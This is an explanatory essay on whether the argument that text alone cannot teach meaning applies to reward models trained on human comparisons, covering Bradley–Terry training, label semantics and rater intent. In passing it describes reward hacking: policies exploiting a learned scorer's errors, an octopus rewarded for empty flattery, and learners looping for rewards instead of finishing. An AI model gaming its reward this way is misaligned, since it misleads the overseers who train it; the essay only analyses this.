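# Whether the argument that text alone cannot teach meaning applies to reward models trained on comparisons

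## The argument about text and meaning, and how a reward model is trained

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. Developers of chat systems train it on comparisons in which raters look at two replies to the same prompt and say which is better. The reward model learns to predict the raters' choices. Developers then use its scores to steer the training of a language model, a system that learns by predicting text, towards replies that people would choose.

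In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding) that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it gets. Their argument was about language models, but it also seems to apply to reward models, which take in only text too. Unlike ordinary text, though, a reward model's training data include a label on each pair of replies that records which one a rater preferred. Whether these labels make a difference depends on exactly what Bender and Koller claim and on what the labels do in training.

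Doubts about what text alone can teach are older than language models. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, trace them to a 1967 result by E. M. Gold. Gold showed that a learner who sees endless grammatical sentences, but is never told which strings are ungrammatical, has no general guarantee of arriving at the right grammar. Researchers later avoided this problem by setting an easier goal, which was to learn a probability distribution over strings instead of the exact grammar. Today's language models descend from that approach. Bender and Koller raise a different objection. They accept that statistics can teach a great deal about which strings occur where, but deny that this amounts to learning meaning.

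### Form, intent and meaning

Bender and Koller use *form* to mean the observable side of language, such as marks on paper, the bytes of a text file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth. A *communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to convey or bring about by saying something. On their account, intents are always about something outside language. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants an actual window to be open. The intent can also be about something that isn't a physical object, such as a bank account or a world that exists only in the speaker's imagination.

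They then define meaning as a relation. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents. Meaning is a set M of pairs drawn from the two:

M ⊆ E × I

A pair (e, i) belongs to M when speakers can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. One expression can evoke many intents. For example, "It's cold in here" may be a remark about the heating or a request to shut the door. Many expressions can also evoke the same intent. On this definition, *understanding* e means recovering i from e.

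Bender and Koller also use the term *standing meaning* for what an expression contributes every time anyone uses it. In an example from Wittgenstein, which Cheng and Cotterell reuse, a builder on a construction site shouts "Slab!" The standing meaning is a slab, and the intent is that a coworker should bring one. The coworker works out the standing meaning from the form, and then works out the intent from the standing meaning and what he knows about the site and the man shouting. Bender and Koller think that a learner confined to form fails at the first step, because even a standing meaning has to connect with the world somewhere. For a sentence, the connection is that one can check whether it is true of some state of affairs.

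### The octopus test

Bender and Koller argue from a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O has never seen either island and knows no English at first, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it can predict very well how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Bender and Koller ask how long A will take to notice.

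At first the islanders' messages are small talk about their days, and O manages by producing the kind of sentence B used to produce. This stage is meant to show how little fluent conversation proves. Small talk serves a social purpose, and a reply that is consistent with the earlier messages is usually enough.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks how it went and what might improve it. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had the materials. But O has noticed that B used to respond to similarly worded messages by praising the idea, so it sends A some praise. A may well be satisfied, but in Bender and Koller's view that is only because she reads the message as the reaction of someone who followed the instructions. A listener's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the speaker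 understands, which has some bearing on any method that trains a system on listeners' satisfaction.

In the last stage, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon from them. O cannot rely on patterns in past conversations, because a useful answer requires some ingenuity and knowledge of which things in the world the words refer to. Bender and Koller say that A would detect O's deception at this point if she survived long enough. They put a similar question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

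Present-day chat systems give sensible advice about bears and sticks, contrary to what Bender and Koller's bear example predicts. This does not refute their argument outright, partly because O overheard only one pair of islanders, while a modern system's training text includes many pages about surviving bears. More importantly here, the most capable models no longer learn from text alone. Developers add a later stage of training on human preferences, and Cheng and Cotterell write that this stage injects "a signal about communicative success that raw corpora do not contain". If they are right, the competence of chat systems is poor evidence about text-only learning, and any account of that competence has to explain what the preferences added.

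### The argument in numbered steps

Taken apart, the argument runs as follows.

1. Meaning is the relation M between expressions and communicative intents, and to understand an expression is to recover the intent from it.
2. Communicative intents are about things outside language.
3. The learner's training data contain only form.
4. A learner that has only form cannot find out which intents go with which expressions.
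5. Therefore the learner cannot learn meaning from its training.

Premise 1 is a definition. Philosophers who define meaning differently, for example as the things a word refers to or its role among other words, will reject the argument here, whatever they think of machines. Premise 3 describes a data set, and it is true by construction for a language model that has only ever predicted text. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 4, whose main support is premise 2. If intents concern things outside language, a learner with access only to language cannot form a guess about an intent and test it. The octopus illustrates premise 4 but does not prove it. The argument concludes that language modelling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", words that *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) singles out as central to the 2020 paper. This conclusion is very strong, because "in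 principle" rules out more text and bigger models as remedies.

Cheng and Cotterell have since proved a result that resembles premise 4. They treat the speaker's intent, the utterance and the context as random variables and ask how much uncertainty about the intent the utterance leaves. The uncertainty, which they measure as entropy (H), splits in two:

H(intent | utterance) = H(intent | utterance, context) + I(intent; context | utterance)

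The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the intent that remains even for a listener who was there. It is usually small, because people mostly understand each other. The second is the information about the intent that only the context supplies, so no processing of the utterance can recover it. If "Slab!" leaves two intents equally likely, and only a look at the site would tell them apart, no system that works from the word alone can be right more than half the time. This limit holds for every representation of text, whatever data or supervision produced it, so it applies to reward models too.

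This claim still differs from premise 4. Cheng and Cotterell bound how well anyone can interpret a particular utterance without its context, whereas premise 4 concerns learning the relation M. Even a fluent speaker who knows every pair in M would be subject to that bound when reading "Slab!" without context. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as context, and both language models and reward models receive a good deal of it.

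### From comparisons to scores

The standard method for training a reward model comes from work on summarising text and became widely known through InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team began with GPT-3, which had already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of internet text. About 40 contractors wrote good replies to some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those replies. Contractors then ranked the models' replies to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained the reward model on those rankings.

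The reward model therefore starts as a language model. The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Ouyang and colleagues removed this layer and had the network output a single number instead. Lambert gives code for the most common design in *Lecture 2* of his course on training with human feedback. That design replaces the removed layer with one linear layer, which takes the list of numbers the network has computed by the final token of the reply, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. Everything beneath the linear layer comes from pretraining, so the network does not have to learn to read from the comparisons alone.

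A comparison, one training item, consists of a prompt, two replies and a label that says which reply the rater preferred. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One reply says that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones, while the other trails off into "basically just physics". The rater picks the first. Raters often record more than a choice, and an early interface for Anthropic's Claude had them rate each pair on an eight-point scale. But almost everyone reduces such judgments to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of the same course. Training does not use the rater's reasons. When raters rank several replies at once, the ranking is split into pairs. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine replies, which gives between 6 and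 36 comparisons per prompt.

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired contests. Write r(x, A) for the score of reply A to prompt x. The model then gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

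The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and as the gap in favour of A grows, the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

Training adjusts the network so that the choices raters made come out as probable as possible. For a single comparison with chosen reply c and rejected reply d, the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

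loss = −ln σ(r(x, c) − r(x, d))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen reply scores far above the rejected one, and large when the rejected reply scores higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. A large neural network computes the rewards.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 raters compare replies A and B to one prompt, and 75 of them prefer A. What scores fit best? The formula has to give 0.75, so the odds in favour of A have to be 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

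r(x, A) − r(x, B) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

Minimizing the average loss gives the same gap, ln 3, or about 1.10. At that gap, the loss is −ln 0.75, about 0.29, on each of the 75 comparisons that A won and −ln 0.25, about 1.39, on each of the 25 that B won, which averages 0.56. The average rises to 0.69 if there is no gap. It also rises, to 0.63, if the gap widens to 2, because the added loss on the comparisons that B won outweighs the reduction on those that A won.

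So the data fix the gap. They do not fix the scores. A could have 1.10 and B zero, or A could have 101.10 and B 100. Add any constant k to the scores of all replies to a prompt and it drops out of the subtraction:

(r(x, A) + k) − (r(x, B) + k) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding a constant to every score changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. The constant can differ between prompts, because each comparison is between replies to the same prompt. A score of 3 on its own therefore doesn't indicate whether a reply is good. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, so they shifted the scores so that the replies their contractors had written averaged zero.

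*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model, gives a practical example of this. Its developers ran a publicly available reward model over several sets of human comparisons. In the set with by far the longest replies, both replies in each pair received high positive scores, which does not mean that raters liked the rejected ones. For the same reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of worth and recommends, among other checks, testing the model on comparisons it has not seen. On such comparisons, the InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of other raters 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another.

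### What the scores are for

Once the reward model exists, developers use it to train the policy, the language model that will actually talk to people. The policy gets a prompt and writes a reply, the reward model scores the reply, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that replies with high scores become more likely. Left alone, this would drive the policy towards whatever strange text happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started as. In Lambert's notation, training maximises

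J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref the starting model, y a reply that the policy wrote, D a standard measure of the distance between two distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and β the weight of the penalty. A constant added to every score for a prompt makes no difference here either, since it raises the reward of all possible replies equally. For InstructGPT the method worked strikingly well. Raters preferred the replies of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

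By 2026, developers no longer relied almost entirely on learned reward models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback as one of three sources of rewards. For mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer or run the tests. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and have a language model judge the reply on each one and combine the verdicts into a number. Most developers prefer to check replies by program where they can. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that a program that runs tests costs almost nothing and can't be swayed by flattery, while a learned scorer is an approximation with errors that the policy can find and exploit. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of Mellum 2 could check the answers to every prompt in their training set by program and trained no reward model.

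Much of what people ask of a chat system has no such check, and developers handle these requests differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports abandoning reward models that output a single score. Instead, the policy itself judges replies using rubrics, which requires only a small set of human annotations. *Rufus-Air* keeps a Bradley–Terry reward model for general helpfulness, alongside separate stages for reasoning and coding, but reports that its scores are noisy and that the better reply does not always get the higher score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work in which combining rubrics with program checks worked better than using either alone. The reward model trained on comparisons is now one method among several, but it is the clearest test of Bender and Koller's argument because human preference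 enters its training most directly, as a single mark attached to two texts.

### The question

The numbered argument can be applied to a reward model by treating the model as the learner. Premises 1 and 2 are about language and mention no learner, so a label in a training set cannot make them false, although whether the label conveys anything about an intent matters a good deal to premise 1. Premise 3, that the learner's training data contain only form, is false for a reward model if the rater's label is more than form. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* observed in 2021 that the argument supports no strong prediction about models that developers fine-tune to output labels, and Bender and Koller themselves allow exceptions for some kinds of data. If the label is itself just form, premise 3 holds, and the label can defeat the argument only by giving the learner a way to find out which intents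 go with which expressions, and so making premise 4 false.

Showing that the argument fails for reward models would also not prove that they learn meaning. Premise 3 could be false of them and the conclusion still true, if form and labels together left the relation M as undetermined as form alone does. The first question is therefore which of premises 1 to 4, if any, the comparison label makes false, and the second is what the labels add.

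## Whether a comparison label is more than form

Bender and Koller's (2020) argument in *Climbing towards NLU* is limited to systems trained on form alone. Later in the paper, they name several kinds of training data that contain something more. Their general rule is that a system could conceivably learn meaning from such data "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data". Comparisons between two replies are not among their examples, but the examples are similar enough to show how the rule would apply.

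### The data that Bender and Koller exempt

One example is a collection of dialogues with notes on whether each exchange succeeded. The notes can simply record signs of stress, or the listener's eye movements, which Koller studied in 2012. If someone says "Press the button on the left" and the listener looks at a lamp, the eye movement shows that the instruction has failed. Bender and Koller say that such data contain "a signal about the felicitous uses of forms", that is, about which words work in which circumstances.

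A comparison resembles these notes in that it records how a person reacted to a piece of language, which the text alone does not show. But eye movements also show which object the person looked at, such as the lamp or the button, and so give a learner evidence about what a word refers to. A preference label identifies only one of two texts. The label is also relative, so one of two useless replies is still marked as better, whereas a success note can show that an exchange failed. Finally, the eye movements are those of the person the speaker is addressing, while a rater often judges replies to a prompt that somebody else wrote.

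Bender and Koller also exempt some labelled data sets. In a reading-comprehension set, each item pairs a passage and a question with the correct answer. In an entailment set, each item pairs two texts with a label for whether the first implies the second. For example, "Kim sold Lee a bicycle" entails "Lee bought a bicycle". Discussing systems trained on reading comprehension, Bender and Koller write that their arguments "do not apply to such scenarios". The data specify semantic relations between texts, so a sufficiently sophisticated network might learn some aspects of meaning from them.

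An entailment item and a comparison look almost the same, since each has two texts and a label, but the labels record different relations. Entailment depends on what the two sentences mean, and one definition covers every pair. A rater's preference is not a relation of meaning. The rater may choose a reply because it is true, polite or short, and the label is the same in each case. Meaning affects the label only when the rater's reason has to do with what the replies say.

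Even for entailment, Bender and Koller leave open what the label achieves. They write that, depending on one's perspective, the system has either learned to find instances of entailment without understanding the text or received a training signal that goes beyond pure form.

In their remaining example, Bender and Koller imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub and then asking it to run a program. They think it would have no way to do so, because the text of a program does not include what happens when a computer runs it. Colleagues pointed out to them that much of this code comes with unit tests, which specify what a function should return for a given input. For instance, the line assertEquals(square(3), 9) specifies that the function "square" should return 9 when given 3. Bender and Koller accept that a system could conceivably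 learn the meaning of Java from such lines, but only if the developer equips it "with the ability to identify and interpret unit tests". They say such a learner has partial grounding in addition to the form.

Although a unit test is text, it can teach more than an ordinary line of code because its content depends on what the program does when it runs. A comparison label also depends on an event outside the file, the rater's choice, but less strictly. A computer that runs square(3) gets 9 every time, whereas two raters often choose differently between the same replies.

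### An outside fact or one more symbol

On one of two readings, a comparison label records a fact about the world outside the text, namely that a person read two replies and chose one of them. Premise 3, that the training data contain only form, is then false for reward models, and the argument as it stands does not apply to them.

On the other reading, the label is one more symbol. In a data file it may be a 0 or a 1, or the order in which the two replies appear, and a learner can't tell from the label alone that it stands for somebody's choice. A learner that treats the label like any other character can learn which texts it tends to accompany, but that is a pattern in form. On this reading, the label helps only if developers built the learner to treat it as a verdict.

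Reward models are learners of this kind, because the training loss has the verdict built in. Write Δ for the gap between the score of the chosen reply and the score of the rejected one. The loss on a comparison is −ln σ(Δ), and its slope is

d(loss)/dΔ = −(1 − σ(Δ))

Every comparison pushes up Δ, the score of the reply that the rater chose minus the score of the other, because the loss always falls as Δ rises. The strength of the push, 1 − σ(Δ), is the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. It is 0.5 if the model scored both replies equally and 0.05 if it already gave the rater's choice a probability of 95%. The label determines only the direction of the push and is never part of the text that the network reads. By contrast, when a language model trains on a transcript that prints both replies and then "Preferred: A", the final letter is one token among hundreds and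 has the same weight in the loss as any other.

So developers have equipped the reward model to identify the labels, but it is less clear that they have equipped it to interpret them. Suppose a clerical error swaps all the labels, so that "chosen" now marks the reply that the rater liked less. Training works the same way but pushes the scores in the opposite direction. Or suppose that the label records which reply is longer. The formula is the same, and the network learns to measure length. The loss specifies only that one reply outranks the other and that a single number for each reply has to account for the ranking, not what the ranking is about. The developers know what it is about, and they use that knowledge when they decide to train a policy towards high scores.

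Whether this is enough depends on how much equipping a learner needs. In his 2020 essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, the computer scientist Julian Michael argues that unit tests are easy to spot from their form, so nobody has to teach a language model that they are special. When a model has read as far as "assertEquals(square(3),", predicting what comes next usually amounts to working out the square of 3.

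The same reasoning covers the transcript that ends in "Preferred:". A system that predicts the next letter well has learned something about how raters choose, whether or not its developers singled that letter out. If Michael is right, the reward model's loss makes learning from the label more efficient, but the information is already in the data. He also cautions that programmers decide which outputs to test, and that if their habits are systematic, a learner may be unable to tell those habits apart from the way Java runs. The same caution applies here, because raters also have habits.

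The first reading is better, at least by Bender and Koller's standard. They allow that entailment labels may provide a signal beyond pure form, though an entailment label is also an arbitrary symbol until a developer builds a task around it. If a developer's declaration is enough to make that label more than form, it is hard to see why a reward model's loss would not be enough for a comparison label. Premise 3 is therefore false for reward models. But the rule about exempt data applies only "to the extent that" its condition holds, so a comparison label can teach meaning only to the extent that the raters' choices depended on meaning.

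### Later statements about human feedback

Bender has since commented briefly on systems trained with human feedback. In slides for a November 2024 talk, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, she says that the model captures only which words are likely to come next, while the whole system is designed to produce text that is plausible and also "likely to get high scores from human raters". She describes the ratings as a target for developers and does not discuss them as evidence from which a system might learn about intents.

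Earlier that year, in slides titled *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, Bender asked whether computers can recognise communicative intent. She allows that a calculator can, in a very limited way, since its user wants to know what an expression comes to. A booking system can too, within the range of actions it can take. For a language model used as a chatbot, with ChatGPT as the example, her answer is "No". ChatGPT had been trained on human feedback, so Bender evidently does not think such training changes the answer. But she is discussing the policy, not the reward model, and she gives no separate argument about the labels.

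In her more general statements, Bender emphasizes what the training data contain. In *Stochastic Parrots*, an essay from May 2026, Bender (2026) requotes a 2021 passage saying that a language model's text cannot be grounded in communicative intent because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". She and her colleagues wrote it in 2020, about models that had only predicted text. In her slides, Bender (2025) likewise names GPT-3 and similar models as the ones whose only input is form. She has also told TIME that expecting a system to learn something absent from its training data is expecting magic. On that principle, adding a record of people's choices to the data should at least reopen the question of what a system can learn.

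The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Some remarks on Large Language Models*, answers the objection that nothing can learn meaning from form alone by arguing that ChatGPT was not trained on form alone. His main evidence is instruction data, in which annotators write "please summarize this text", then a text, then a summary. The word "summarize" consistently appears with the thing it denotes, which he thinks helps the model learn what a user who writes that word wants. He grants that such cases probably occur in ordinary text too, but thinks direct instruction is much easier to learn from.

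Goldberg calls human feedback the least interesting step in ChatGPT's training and describes it as people demonstrating how the AI should respond. In a comparison, raters choose between replies instead of demonstrating one, so his argument does not carry over directly. A comparison never shows the learner what a word denotes, so the link has to emerge over many pairs. For example, if raters keep choosing the shorter reply whenever the prompt contains "briefly", the labels connect that word with what people who use it want. One commenter on Goldberg's essay was half convinced about words such as "summarise" and "translate", but doubted that the method would work for "chair" or "dog". The same doubt applies to comparisons, because the network can measure a reply's length from the text but can't observe a dog that way.

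### An octopus that receives marks

In another set of slides, Bender says the octopus fails because a learner needs access to the outside world to form and test hypotheses about communicative intents. A preference label looks like a way to test such a hypothesis. The following extension of the octopus test explores how far a label can serve that purpose. The extension and all its variants are original to this report.

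After cutting the cable, O sends A two replies to each message instead of one. A assumes that B cannot decide between them and marks the one she thinks is better. As in the original story, O has listened to the islanders for years. It also knows that a mark ranks one reply above the other, which is all that the loss builds into a reward model, but it does not know why A marks as she does. O writes the replies, as a policy does, and learns to predict the marks, as a reward model does. The question is what O could learn from predicting them.

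In the first case, small talk, A writes "Another day without fish". B always used to answer such messages with advice about bait, and if O only imitates B, it sends advice too. Now O sends two replies, one offering advice and the other sympathy, and A keeps marking the sympathy. From the marks, O can learn what A wants when she writes such a message, rather than what B used to send. Wanting sympathy is a communicative intent, so O has some evidence about which intents go with which expressions, and it can use that evidence without knowing anything about fish. An eavesdropper might eventually have guessed this from A's irritated answers to B, but the marks make it much clearer.

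In the catapult case, A describes her invention and asks how to improve it. One of O's replies praises the design, and the other suggests a longer throwing arm. What O can learn depends on how A decides which reply to mark.

Suppose first that A marks whichever reply is friendlier. O learns that she prefers replies with praise, and suggestions that follow a compliment. It can then predict every mark without knowing anything about arms, ropes or coconuts. The data still contain more than form, because the marks are facts about A, who is outside the text. But they make O's original problem worse by rewarding the empty praise that hid its ignorance.

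Now suppose that O sends two suggestions each time, and that A builds both versions, fires each ten times and marks the suggestion that made the coconut fly farther, ignoring tone. The marks now depend on how catapults behave. To predict them for suggestions that A has not tried, O needs something that tracks the effects of a longer arm or a heavier coconut. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes a similar point about real systems, that the scorer needs to know which answer is correct to predict which one a person would prefer. This is true only if the person's preference follows correctness, as A's does when she tests the catapults but not when she goes by tone.

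O would also have its years of listening to build on. In the 2020 discussion of the paper, which Michael quotes, Bender allowed that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could combine it with the structure of language and learn a lot. Michael illustrates this with an octopus that knows from text where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark and from warm to cool, but not what "light" or "warm" refer to. It climbs out of the sea and asks A for examples. After seeing a few, it can use all the other colour words too, including "lavender", which nobody has shown it.

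The marks give O a weaker link to the world than that. A shows Michael's octopus actual colours, whereas O sees neither the catapult nor the coconut. O learns that some kinds of suggestion outrank others, and it may come to predict the rankings of new designs very well. But it has no referential grounding for "rope", since the marks do not show it a rope or anything else. It also cannot learn from them how far the coconut flew, or whether the preferred design was any good.

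A single mark looks the same to O in both variants. Only the pattern over many marks could show what A is responding to, and that pattern may be misleading if her reasons are mixed. Suppose A tests the suggestions one time in five and otherwise marks the friendlier reply, and friendliness is unrelated to which suggestion works. If O tracks only friendliness, it predicts all the marks A gave without testing (80% of the total) and half of the rest (10%). O could therefore be right 90% of the time without having learned anything about catapults.

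When the bear arrives, A has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. She can try one reply at most, so she cannot compare results as she did with the catapult, and if the advice is bad enough, she will not survive to mark it. O has to rely on what it learned from earlier marks. If those marks depended on tone, its best guess is something reassuring. If they depended on tests of the catapult, O may have learned something about levers and sturdy wood that also applies to sticks, though nothing guarantees this. Being able to rank replies also isn't enough, because O must first think of a useful one.

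Real reward models are in a similar position. They stand in for human feedback that developers collected earlier, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes. When the policy writes something new, there may be no rater to correct the score. Developers can collect more comparisons later and use them to correct mistakes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating models with fresh comparisons about once a week, which would be too late to help in an emergency.

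### Escaping the argument without learning meaning

The octopus whose marks depend on tone has training data that go beyond form, yet it learns nothing about catapults. So when Bender and Koller's argument does not rule out that a system can learn meaning, that is no evidence that the system has learned it.

Bender and Koller draw the same distinction for labelled data sets. Right after exempting reading comprehension from their argument, they warn against reading too much into good results on such tasks. They cite two studies from 2019 in which BERT, an early language model, had learned quirks of the data rather than meaning. On entailment, for example, a system might do well by answering "entailed" whenever the second text reuses the words of the first. It would then be predicting labels about meaning without using meaning. Comparisons leave even more room for such shortcuts, since some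 of the raters' reasons have nothing to do with meaning. Experiments are needed to tell whether trained reward models take them.

Bender and Koller also offer a warning sign that is unreliable for comparisons. They say that if a system scores higher on a labelled task than the annotators' rate of agreement with one another, the task probably has statistical quirks that do not represent meaning. Suppose again that 75 of 100 raters prefer A to B. Two raters picked at random from a large group with the same split agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. A reward model that always predicts A is right 75% of the time, so it beats that rate without exploiting any quirk. A score below the annotators' agreement is not reassuring either, because a model can also reach it by shortcuts.

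Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) argue in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* that passing a test such as the octopus test is only evidence of understanding, not its definition, and that a system might fail and still understand. They recommend specifying exactly which ability a test is meant to measure. For the octopus, the ability to predict A's marks is too broad. A better test would use pairs in which tone and function conflict, such as a warm message whose advice would weaken the catapult and a curt one whose advice would improve it. An octopus that had learned only tone would rank every such pair the wrong way round. One that ranked them correctly would probably have learned something about how changes to a catapult affect its throw, even if it could not recognise a real rope.

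## Whether a preference label carries communicative intent

Bender and Koller exempt richer data from their argument to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. In the octopus story this was fairly simple, because A wrote the messages, marked the replies and wanted the catapult to work. In commercial rating, people with different aims usually fill these roles.

### Whose intent

Suppose a user writes, "My landlord is putting the rent up by 20%. What can I say?" She may want a message to send, or to know what arguments she has. Reply A lists four arguments that tenants use, Reply B is a short, polite email to the landlord, and a rater picks B.

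The user has a communicative intent in Bender and Koller's sense, about a real landlord and a real rent. The rater wants to answer the question of which reply is better, and presumably also wants to get paid. The company wants a product that customers will like, and it writes guidelines to steer the raters toward choosing replies that serve that goal. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The contractors had to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but had to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. So the same two replies could get opposite labels even though the user wanted the same thing.

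The rater's choice of B is evidence about the user's intent only through his reading of her message. He may have chosen B because he thought she wanted an email, because he thought she wanted arguments but found the four in A unconvincing, or because he was following a guideline that favours short replies. Since he never met the user, his choice can't reveal anything about her in particular that her words don't. If the learner already knows that half of the people who send this message want an email, the chance that this user wanted one is 50% both before and after the rater picks B.

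It would be different if the user rated the replies herself. If she picks the kind of reply she wanted nine times out of ten, her choice of B raises the chance that she wanted B's kind of reply from 50% to 90%. Bai and colleagues collected roughly this kind of comparison, since their crowdworkers chose between replies to their own messages, although they were also paid to write those messages.

A stranger's choice is still useful for learning M, the relation in Premise 4 that pairs each expression with the intents that speakers can use it to evoke. A system can learn M from how people generally interpret a prompt's words, without knowing what this particular user wanted, and a rater's choice reflects one person's interpretation. If raters keep choosing ready-made messages over lists of arguments when a prompt ends in "What can I say?", the labels are evidence that people can use those words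 to ask for something to send. The labels are useful for this only to the extent that raters read prompts the way users mean them. The instruction to skip very unclear prompts also removes some of the comparisons that would be most informative about how readers resolve ambiguity.

It is disputed whether the two replies have any communicative intent behind them, since a policy wrote them and Bender denies that a language model means anything by its text. The label is informative either way, because the rater can understand the email from the standing meanings of its sentences and judge how the landlord would interpret it without deciding whether the policy meant it. But if Bender is right, the replies, unlike ordinary text, are not examples of somebody putting an intent into words, so the evidence about intents has to come from the prompt and the label.

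### Signs and messages

A label can be evidence about an intent without being a message. In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) distinguishes two kinds of meaning. He points out that one can't say that a patient's spots meant measles but that he didn't have measles. The spots are a natural sign, and nobody is using them to say anything. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, and they still mean that if the conductor is mistaken. Grice calls this second kind of meaning nonnatural and explains it by what somebody intends.

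The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* divides Grice's account into three conditions. The speaker intends to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief. She also intends the audience to recognise that intention, and she intends this recognition to be their reason for forming the belief. The last condition excludes cases such as showing Mr X a photograph of another man being overfamiliar with Mrs X. Grice denies that this act has nonnatural meaning, because the photograph would have made Mr X suspicious even if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene is different, because it will persuade Mr X only if he takes it as an attempt to tell him something and not as a doodle.

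Whether the rater's intention matters depends on who receives the label. For the company's staff, a click is like Grice's drawing, whose effect depends on the viewer recognising what the artist intends. The staff asked a question, and they take the click as the rater's answer. Their trust depends on what they think he was trying to do, so they would discard his labels if they found out he had been clicking at random to finish early. For the reward model, the click is more like Grice's photograph, which can have its effect whatever the person showing it intends. A given label changes the scores in the same way whether the rater meant it or his finger slipped. Grice also requires that recognising the intention give the audience a reason for its response and not merely cause it, whereas in training the label is only a cause.

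Even if the click is a message to the staff, the rater is telling them only which response is better, and nothing about landlords. The click may also indicate what the user meant, but only as a natural sign, because it depends on how the rater understood her.

Under Bender and Koller's rule, a label that merely indicates how a rater read a prompt can count as data in which intent is represented. The eye movements that they exempt are not messages either. A listener who looks at the lamp isn't trying to tell anyone that the instruction failed, but the look shows that it did.

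It still matters whether raters mean something by their choices, because a choice meant as a message can convey more than the same choice would indicate by itself. Suppose the rater finds the email slightly worse written than the list, but chooses it because he wants the developers to know that people who ask this want something to send. A learner that recognised his purpose could learn about a whole class of requests from one comparison, while one that treated the click as a sign of what he liked would need many comparisons to learn the same thing and would at first misjudge his taste in prose.

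### Rewards and punishments as messages

Experiments on teaching suggest that people tend to use feedback this way. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked participants to teach a virtual dog to walk along a path and into a house without stepping into the garden. They designed the task so that two kinds of learner would respond very differently to the same feedback. One treats a biscuit as a sign that its last move was correct, while the other treats biscuits as something to collect.

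Suppose the owner gives a biscuit, worth +1, for each step towards the house and a scolding, worth −0.5, for each step back. A dog that reads these as signals soon learns to walk to the house. But a dog that wants the highest total can score more by stepping forward and back forever, because each round trip adds 0.5. Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle. An owner who thinks of feedback as an incentive should avoid creating these cycles.

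In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single moves, each by a different dog, on a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats. Thirty-six participants created at least one positive reward cycle. The researchers had also asked participants whether a dog would like various mixtures of scolding and praise, and they used the answers to check cycles that contained punishments, so the result did not depend only on their own assumptions about how much a scolding hurts. In a follow-up with 80 people, 36 of the 40 whose slider offered only physical treatment created at least one such cycle, as did 35 of the 40 whose slider offered only words.

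Three further experiments, each with 180 participants, tested whether people would stop once they saw the problem. The participants taught a learner that changed in response to their feedback over ten simulated days. Some learners treated feedback as signals, while others maximised reward. People taught all of them to stay on the path, but reliably taught the complete task only to those that treated feedback as signals. The reward maximisers collected praise on the path instead of finishing. Their teachers did not cut the rewards to stop this, and in one experiment they gave more rewards to the learners that exploited them best. The pattern was similar when the learner was a virtual child who could only be praised or scolded.

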